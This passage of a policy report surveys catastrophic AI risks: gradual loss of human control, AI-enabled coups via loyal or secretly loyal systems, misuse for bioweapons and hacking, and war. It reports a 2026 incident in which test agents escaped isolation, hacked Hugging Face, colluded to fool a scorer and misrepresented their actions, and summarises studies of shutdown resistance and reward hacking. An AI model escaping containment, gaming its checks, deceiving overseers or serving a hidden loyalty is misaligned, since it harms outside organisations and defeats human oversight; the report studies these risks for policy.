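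In the milder version of this outcome, people remain rich and comfortable but lose influence over the direction of the economy and government. In the more extreme version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Either could count as permanent AI control in the sense used here, but only if people had no realistic way left to reverse it.

### Whether voters or aligned AI could change course

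An obvious objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people would notice they were losing control and would have many years to act. Voters could tax AI companies, reserve some decisions for humans or ban AI from policing. If developers had solved alignment, the AI systems themselves could warn people and help them keep control. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why these responses would fail.

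They reply that even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, the overall result could still harm people. A company's AI would maximise the company's profits and an army's AI would strengthen the army, so both would be aligned with their owners. The company might still replace its workers and lobby against regulation, because both were profitable.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that voters' ability to correct the problem would also weaken. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence elections and public opinion. Remedies could also move the problem instead of solving it. Chin, whose account of gradual loss of control builds on a similar scenario, concludes that much of the protection would have to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues agree that governments could redistribute AI profits.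 But people who live on government payments and contribute little in taxes have less power over the government than people whose work funds it.

These replies show only that correction could fail. Norway was a stable democracy before it became rich from oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its workers, soldiers and civil servants, so it is only a partial test. Timing matters a great deal, because voters have much more leverage if they act while employers and governments still need them than if they wait until unemployment is widespread.

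The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. If governments can still halt that progress when the harm becomes clear, people need not lose control entirely. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments could, because a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. An international agreement might remove that pressure, so the risk of a gradual loss of control, like that of a sudden one, depends partly on whether countries can coordinate.

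### Degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for events ranging from a chatbot ignoring its instructions to the end of humanity. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. Apollo Research then proposed three degrees:

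- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, ending in human extinction.

These categories do not clearly cover a future in which AI permanently controls a living, prosperous humanity. Such a future is not bounded, because it cannot be contained, but it is not extinction either. Uuk and colleagues describe the strict category as high severity combined with high persistence, which would include this outcome. A policy table needs this broader definition, or it will leave out the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider most.

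Apollo Research also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access that a single trigger could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Society could enter this state because people gave AI systems too much access or because the systems expanded their own. Apollo Research thinks a loss of control would eventually follow unless countermeasures kept working, because each change to a system or its surroundings brings another chance of triggering one.

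Whether a serious failure will happen "eventually" depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, and it would keep rising towards certainty. But if improving safeguards halved the risk each year, starting from 1 per cent, the total chance would never exceed about 2 per cent. Apollo Research's advice to delay the vulnerable state makes sense in either case, provided people use the time to improve the safeguards.

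### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The clearest evidence from outside a designed experiment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face.

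For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes large teams of them cooperating to cheat, with some risking failure at their own tasks to help the group. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer in order to fool it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators saw, an agent had misrepresented what it was doing.

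The agents' cheating didn't help them. OpenAI found that many already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. OpenAI concluded that one cause of the cheating was persistence on apparently impossible tasks, and an AI can behave this way without hating people or wanting to rule them.

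The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can take serious actions nobody authorised, cooperate in doing so and gain access to other organisations' systems. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. OpenAI was also slow to correct the problem. One of its teams had seen signs of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI detected the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

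But OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the model. The incident did not show that AI systems could keep their access against people determined to remove them, or that they could run the industries they depend on. Judging by the damage reported so far, it fits Apollo Research's category of "deviation". The independent evidence is also narrow. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist, says that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July and that the agreement with OpenAI excluded questions beyond the agents' behaviour in the attack.

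Cotra nevertheless felt that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents secretly establishing themselves inside an AI company, weakening its monitoring and recruiting newer models. They would gain control of the company as it handed over more work, and could take power once governments and armies depended on its systems. She uses the figure to describe how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of takeover, and she gives little weight to the barriers that remain. She acknowledges that these agents were not trying very hard to hide or plan for the long term, but thinks they could easily have done more.

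An earlier assessment suggests that at least one of those barriers was still substantial in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its authorisation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, models at all four companies could start minimal rogue deployments, but a METR tester placed inside Anthropic found them "comically bad" at key parts of the process. The July attack suggests that this weakness may not last.

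Others think it is wrong to interpret the incident in terms of takeover. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and says that attributing intent to the models lets the company avoid responsibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's program that accidentally disabled about 10 per cent of the machines on the internet in 1988. The worm led to the first national emergency team for computer security, but building a wider response network took until about 2005.

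Khlaaf's criticism implies that ordinary security rules could block part of the sudden pathway at a modest cost. It leaves open whether they would be enough for stronger models, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security alone to be insufficient as agents improve. The comparison with the Morris worm also works only for accidents that people survive and can study, and whether an AI accident would be one of these is in dispute.

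### How strong the experimental evidence is

Uuk and colleagues give a more cautious picture of the evidence in their review of 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. For each study, they asked whether the test measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all the important aspects of that property, and whether the result would hold in real use. Three of the authors independently rated each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each question, and a majority vote decided the rating.

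Uuk and colleagues classed a study's evidence as speculative if it had even one "insufficient" score. Otherwise, they classed the property as highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the study's result, if the study had at least two "reasonable" scores, and as weakly plausible or weakly implausible if it had fewer. They then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more generous scoring would change the results.

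| Property | Assessments | Judgement | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself and running elsewhere | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning an unintended goal | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
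| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The self-preservation result shows why few of the judgements are strong. One study placed 16 major models in invented crises where somebody was about to shut them down, and some acted to prevent it. But a harmful act was the only way to protect the model's goal in these scenarios, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. In a study of reward hacking, models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at sometimes went on to alter their own reward.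 They did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. Uuk and colleagues do not combine the eight judgements into a risk of losing control, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact. They searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their review does not cover the Hugging Face incident. Nobody designed that incident to provoke deception or cheating, so it partly fills a gap left by the experiments. It particularly strengthens the evidence for reward hacking. The evidence it provides for situational awareness is mixed, because the agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI was scoring them but were wrong about what the scorer checked.

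Uuk and colleagues recommend continued study for several reasons. A loss of control might be irreversible, and researchers can improve the evidence where it is weak. Overestimating the danger could divert regulators from better-established harms, while underestimating it could let safeguards fall behind the technology. Some of the missing evidence may also be impossible to obtain responsibly, because the most realistic test of whether an AI can escape would give it a real opportunity to do so.

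The framework allows for strong negative findings, and one study of situational awareness produced one. But Uuk and colleagues also hold that dangerous behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. A negative result about today's models can therefore never be final, so the tests need to be repeated as models improve. The researchers recommend testing models' behaviour in realistic conditions instead of relying on their self-reports. They also recommend independent evaluators and a system for reporting incidents.

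The review covers only AI that actively resists control, so its findings do not apply to the gradual pathway. To track that pathway, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that people still create.

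## How power could pass to a small group of people

AI could also give lasting control to a few people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that no longer depends on workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Such a government would suit a ruler who wanted to escape every check on power. Because the AI in this case does what its owner wants, solving alignment would not prevent the outcome. It might even help someone trying to seize power, who needs AI that reliably obeys.

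### Why seizing power has taken many people

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A few battalions were sometimes enough, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter would have to win over many soldiers, any of whom could report the plot.

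A dictator who depends on willing police officers faces the same limit after taking power. Any large project needs many willing people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

AI would remove this check only if it could replace people completely. While AI merely helps officials and soldiers, a leader still depends on them to use it, as Davidson argues in an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The argument therefore assumes AI far beyond today's, able to surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy, and to control robots that do a soldier's whole job. If robots will not replace infantry, much of the argument fails, but some of the routes to a coup do not need an automated army.

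### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups more likely: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

A president could seize power using AI that is openly loyal to the presidency. Suppose that during a stand-off with a rival country, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority. If the president later orders the robots to surround the legislature, they may do it. In civilian agencies, the president could replace officials with AI that makes only minimal legal checks, then use it to enforce the law selectively against opponents. Davidson thinks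 a robot army loyal to the president would violate the principles of the US constitution, but he is unsure whether it would be illegal, since nobody has written laws for such an army.

One remedy is to train AI to obey the law instead of a person, but a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires, and the AI may not know enough to judge. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), host Daniel Filan adds that breaking the law is sometimes good for a country. The American colonies left Britain illegally, and an army that always enforced existing law might have stopped them. Davidson accepts that people could lock in too much by training AI to obey the law. He says that a country that automates its army also decides whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody thinks about it.

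A company's leaders have no legal claim to command an army, so they are more likely to use hidden loyalties. A chief executive might first replace the company's researchers with obedient AI, then order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until the army bought systems that contained it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. But in 2025 Forethought judged these models' deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed.

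Davidson describes several other obstacles. Employees or outside testers might find the loyalty, records of the training data might reveal it, or somebody might expose it years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. The company might also fail to build the loyalty into weapons. An army would use hundreds of different automated systems, and the company's model would have to help design them to keep them all under the control of the company's leaders, without military contractors or security staff noticing. He thinks this might be impossible.

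Filan suggests that fear of their own AI might stop the plotters. If a company can build a model that hides its loyalties from everyone else, its leaders should worry that the model is hiding something from them too. Davidson replies that a model trained to pass certain tests may still fail ones it has never seen, and the company could keep its best tests to itself. He also doubts that a company already willing to release a possibly misaligned model would be much more worried after making it loyal to its leaders. But he agrees that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to put its AI in control of an army, which would also hold back a coup.

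If everyone has powerful AI, people can use it to stop a plot to seize power, but they lose that defence if only a small group has access. Forethought expects fewer companies to compete at the frontier as costs rise, and thinks the first to automate AI research could leave the others far behind. Access could also narrow inside each company, because managers would restrict dangerous capabilities for safety reasons and the most senior people could exempt themselves. Those people might then use the AI to hack into an army's automated systems, build weapons without human staff who could raise the alarm, or plan a political campaign to dismantle checks on their power.

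Davidson is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI inside the government or army. Building a secret arsenal from nothing depends on what he calls the more "sci-fi" claims about superintelligence being true. He thinks a leader would more likely use that access to get loyal systems installed, by asking the AI for political advice on how to push them through or technical help in hiding their loyalties.

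This is why he puts much weight on having at least two independent developers. Their models could check each other for hidden loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both.

### Who might seize power

A head of state can act openly, claiming a legitimate reason for each step and defeating opponents along the way. A company's leaders would have to keep their plans secret, which is technically much harder. But they have the strongest AI by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in its development to get exclusive access. Davidson therefore doesn't regard either as clearly more likely to succeed. He is particularly worried about China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed many of the limits on their power. AI there might make an existing autocracy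 permanent rather than overthrow a democracy.

A military faction might not need robots to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell the others that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often work by convincing potential opponents that resistance is pointless, and a widely used AI adviser could convince them all at once.

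One country could also come to dominate the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a small lead widens if growth keeps speeding up, even when every country follows the same path. Suppose an economy doubles in its first year of rapid automation, grows fourfold in the second and eightfold in the third. A country one year behind would have half the leader's output after the first year, a quarter after the second and an eighth after the third. If both economies doubled every year, the follower would always have half. The leader could then make its advantage permanent by claiming sources of power that nobody had yet exploited.

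How the leading country used its advantage would depend on who ruled it. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would be unlikely to dominate the world completely, because many powerful groups there support trade and democracy abroad and American companies would compete to sell AI to other countries. A dictator could override those groups and force the companies to charge extortionate prices. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), however, argues that even if the United States won a race to superintelligence, liberal democracy would probably not survive the resulting concentration of power.

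Domination by a country that stayed democratic is hard to classify by end state. If that country were the United States, its voters could remove their own government, but the roughly 96 per cent of the world's population living elsewhere would have no vote. An assessor has to decide whether 340 million Americans count as a small group. If they do not, the outcome falls under "none of these" and the policy table does not show it separately.

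### Slow erosion and unequal wealth

People could lose power without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best state payments. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe. Many voters are content because they are getting richer.

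This resembles the gradual loss of control to AI, except that a few people still make the important decisions. It requires no single illegal act, so rules against helping with coups would do little to prevent it. Hadshar prefers broader measures, such as giving legislatures, courts and journalists access to the best AI and making companies disclose what their systems can do.

Hadshar acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that almost everyone would lose from such an arrangement, including many people who are powerful now. She replies that events may move too fast for institutions to respond, that people may mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption, and that rising investment returns could buy off much of the elite. Any of these could delay a response, but the shift would become permanent only if the delay lasted until voters, courts and rival companies could no longer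 act. Some trends could also help them respond. 80,000 Hours suggests that competition might give ordinary people access to highly capable models and that AI could make government more transparent.

Great inequality of wealth can exist without giving the rich unchecked power, as long as courts can fine them and voters can tax them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentrated power must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Economic power is also far from fully concentrated today. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. But wealth can help erode other checks on power, because its owners can buy political influence and, with advanced AI, could buy a workforce that never refuses an order.

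Surveys can blur this distinction. For example, the power centralisation category used by Saeri and colleagues also covers inequality. One of their experts thought centralisation was already happening, citing the share of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, held by its ten biggest members. That share indicates that markets are concentrated, but it is poor evidence that anyone has escaped political control. The panel's estimate for this category therefore covers much more than permanent rule by a few people.

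### What could make such rule permanent

Totalitarian regimes have killed tens of millions of people, but none has shown that it can last indefinitely. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, though the Kim family has held North Korea since 1948. Stephen Clare's *Stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, finds that such regimes have fallen through war, internal resistance and failed succession.

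AI could help a ruler stay in power. The ruler could automate the police and use surveillance to identify opponents before they organised. If machines did the work, a general strike would do the government little harm. A large lead in weapons could deter or defeat foreign enemies. The ruler could even instruct an AI system to pursue the same goals after his death, using error-correction techniques to keep those goals from changing.

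Rulers also have to fear their own allies. Davidson argues that the threat of revolt forces dictators to share some power, and that AI could free them from that need by replacing even the people who helped them take over. But the replacement would take time, and generals and ministers who saw it coming would have a strong reason to act against the ruler while they still had power. If a group seized power together, its members could also fall out over who controlled the machines.

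Other countries are a further obstacle, and Clare expects them to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would threaten them all. But they might prefer a deal to a war. Davidson imagines a democratic United States coming to terms with Chinese leaders who use AI to secure their rule indefinitely. More than a billion people would then live under a permanent dictatorship that did not control the world, so an assessor also has to say what share of humanity an outcome must affect to count as catastrophic.

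The fall of past regimes is limited evidence about AI-run ones, because those regimes all depended on human soldiers and officials. But nobody has shown that an AI-run regime could be permanent, with an AI system keeping a dead ruler's goals unchanged through centuries of repairs, upgrades and unforeseen events. That would take far more reliable alignment than developers have achieved. Forethought acknowledges that if a coup used deceptively misaligned AI, its leaders might hold power only until the AI took it for itself, which would result in permanent AI control.

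Davidson thinks the danger of a coup could be temporary. Once AI does much of the work of government, developers could train it to refuse to help anyone seize power, which might make democracies safer from coups than they are now. The greatest risk would come earlier, when AI was already powerful but developers had not yet built in these protections. Extra time would therefore help only if people used it to build them.

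### A state too weak to govern

Efforts to stop anyone from dominating AI could leave the state too weak to govern. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" between tyranny and disorder. The state must be strong enough to enforce laws, and society must be strong enough to restrain the state. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state, and one that cannot govern an "absent Leviathan".

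Advanced AI could make a state too powerful or too weak. AI that took over decisions from individual officials could give leaders closer control of the bureaucracy and make surveillance much easier. But if companies and other private groups gained powerful AI faster than the government did, the state could lose its legitimacy and its ability to govern. For example, people might pay a company to settle disputes and guard their property with AI because the courts and police were too slow. Eventually the government might be unable to tax or regulate that company.

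A government can also have good technology and fail to use it. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI system correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the results. Such slow adoption would hinder a would-be dictator who wanted to automate the state, but it would also make it hard for a democratic government to keep up with private groups that adopted AI quickly.

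Sharing AI widely therefore does not fully address the risk of coups. Forethought would ideally give the public access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. Where that would be too dangerous, it recommends sharing the AI among more people inside companies, their auditors, the executive and the legislature, which would spread power without giving everybody dangerous tools. An absent state has no column of its own in the policy table because such a state could end in recoverable disorder, permanent collapse or the rise of a private ruler.

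### Why there are so few probabilities

Researchers have published far fewer probabilities for permanent rule by a small group than for loss of control to AI. One reason is that few people study the risk of such rule. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled concentration of power, and Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, calls her introduction to the subject one of the only accounts of the overall risk. Another reason is that the event is harder to define than extinction. A forecaster must decide how few people would have to rule, over how much of the world and for how long, then combine the chances that different kinds of plotters would succeed.

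The best-known figures differ on all these points.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | About 10% |
| Stephen Clare | Totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or longer | About a century | Below 1% |
| Bryan Caplan, an economist | World totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |

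Davidson also gave a 10 per cent estimate on the AXRP podcast, without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He thought several of the necessary steps were fairly likely, such as very few companies developing superintelligence. He thought it less likely that a leader would attempt something egregious and that the attempt would work. He gave each of these roughly 40 per cent, which makes 16 per cent for both, and the remaining steps bring the total nearer to 10. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company and a head of state offer separate routes. He gives about the same probability to AI itself taking over.

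Clare describes his estimate as a highly simplified calculation. It depends heavily on his view that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself would have only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. If that chance were 50 per cent, the overall risk would be ten times higher. *David Althaus's Shortform* quotes a much lower figure from Clare's article, about 1 in 30,000 for a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely, which probably comes from an earlier version. Althaus's own estimate is considerably higher, but it is for a regime controlling a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future, which is a different event.

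Caplan's 5 per cent looks larger than Clare's figure mainly because it covers ten centuries, a much longer period. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5 per cent per century. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of totalitarianism that never ends much lower than 5 per cent, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually.

Davidson's figure is higher partly because it includes coups that do not last or spread beyond one country. If one in ten such coups led to permanent rule over most of the world, his 10 per cent would add 1 percentage point to the column for permanent control by a small human group. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, as there is no published estimate. Davidson puts the 30-year risk for the United States at about 2 per cent without AI, so on his figures AI policy could lower the risk by up to about eight percentage points.

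## Misuse, war and harms that compound

AI could contribute to a catastrophe without an AI system or a small group gaining lasting control. Someone might use it to spread a disease, nuclear powers might go to war over it, or several smaller harms might together overwhelm a society. If people recovered, the result would count as a recoverable catastrophe in the policy table. But misuse, war or combined harms could also leave a country so frightened or weak that AI or a few people took permanent control of it.

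### From a capable model to mass harm

Misuse causes mass harm only if several things happen together. An AI system must be capable of helping with a destructive act, and someone who intends mass harm must get access to it. The attacker must then carry out the plan, and doctors, network engineers or police must fail to contain the damage. For a model with a given level of capability, the expected number of AI-assisted catastrophes in a year is roughly

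N × a × e × f

Here *N* is the number of people who intend mass harm, *a* is the share of them who can get the model, *e* is the chance that a person with access carries out an attack in a given year, and *f* is the chance that the response fails. Suppose there are 200 such people, half get access, 1 per cent of those with access carry out an attack each year, and the response fails one time in ten. That gives 0.1 catastrophes a year. A more capable model raises *e*, and publishing a model for anyone to download raises *a* by opening access to all of them at once.

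Even determined groups have had serious difficulty carrying out attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. A weapon can also cause mass harm by accident. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) points out that if AI helps more states and groups make biological weapons, more laboratories could leak them.

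### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease.

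The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), which is not a significant difference. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the other tasks. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

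So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five AI users never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

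The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not quickly turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, or about the much stronger models available by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials.

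Modest help could still matter if it compounded over many steps. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. But Hong and colleagues used their model to estimate only about a 1.3-fold increase for the three central tasks together, again with a wide range. Assessors have to rely on forecasts for the risk of an actual attack, with and without safeguards.

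### Tests of AI hacking

AI can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself, so evaluators can test execution more directly than in biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Two newer models then exceeded the trend and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure their ability.

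In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

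According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

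Safeguards and monitoring limit access to these skills in the publicly released models, but they offer less protection once someone publishes a comparable model for download. Users can remove the safeguards on such a model, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI found that two recent downloadable models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects downloadable models to match the Astra models during 2027.

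An attack on one company would fall far short of a catastrophe. Bales cites the WannaCry attack, which disrupted the UK's National Health Service and cost £92 million, well below even the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. To cause mass deaths, attackers would probably have to disable a service such as electricity or water over a large area for a long time, which AISI's simulation did not test. Very large financial losses might be easier to cause, by attacking many organisations at once. A typical successful run cost $168 in computing, so a thousand would cost about $168,000, though real targets might be much harder to break into.

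Misuse can also lead to lasting control by a few people or by AI. After an engineered pandemic, a frightened public might accept permanent surveillance and emergency rule. Officers planning a coup could use AI hacking tools against their own army. A model that can break into networks without human help could also do so without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

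War destroys so much that both sides could usually do better by agreeing to the likely result without fighting. One reason rational governments fight anyway, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995, is that peace may depend on a promise nobody can enforce. A country about to gain a decisive lead in AI can promise not to use it against its rivals, but those rivals may be unable to punish it for breaking the promise once it has the lead.

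An invented example shows how this could make an attack seem worthwhile. Country B is falling behind country A, and values its independence at 100 and domination by A at 0. If B attacked A's data centres, it would have a 50 per cent chance of staying independent and would lose 20 points either way, so attacking is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A will otherwise dominate it, waiting is worth only 20, so it attacks. If A could make a believable promise that cut that chance to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth 50 and B would not attack. The threat of nuclear retaliation could also prevent the attack. If it raised B's loss from attacking to 60 points, attacking would be worth −10.

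A government acts on what it believes about a rival's AI progress, and it may be wrong because companies and governments keep much of that progress secret. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. A government could likewise start a war over an AI lead that its rival did not have.

History also gives reasons to doubt that a looming shift in power will lead to war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, although some Americans urged it to. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without setting off a wider war. A government worried about AI might also choose limited sabotage, on which some strategists want to base a deterrence policy. Whether sabotage stayed limited would depend on how the victim responded.

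### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can strike back after a surprise attack, using missiles on submarines or mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find. AI could weaken this ability by finding hidden launchers in sensor data, improving missile defences or hacking the systems that carry launch orders. A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might set its missiles to launch at the first warning, or attack while it still could.

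An attacker would need near-perfect success, however. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten, it would need about a 99.5 per cent chance against each. This is less reassuring if one breakthrough in detection could reveal every submarine at once, because the chances would not be independent.

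AI could also reduce the time leaders have to think. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If governments let software respond to warnings because people are too slow, nobody may be able to step in as he did.

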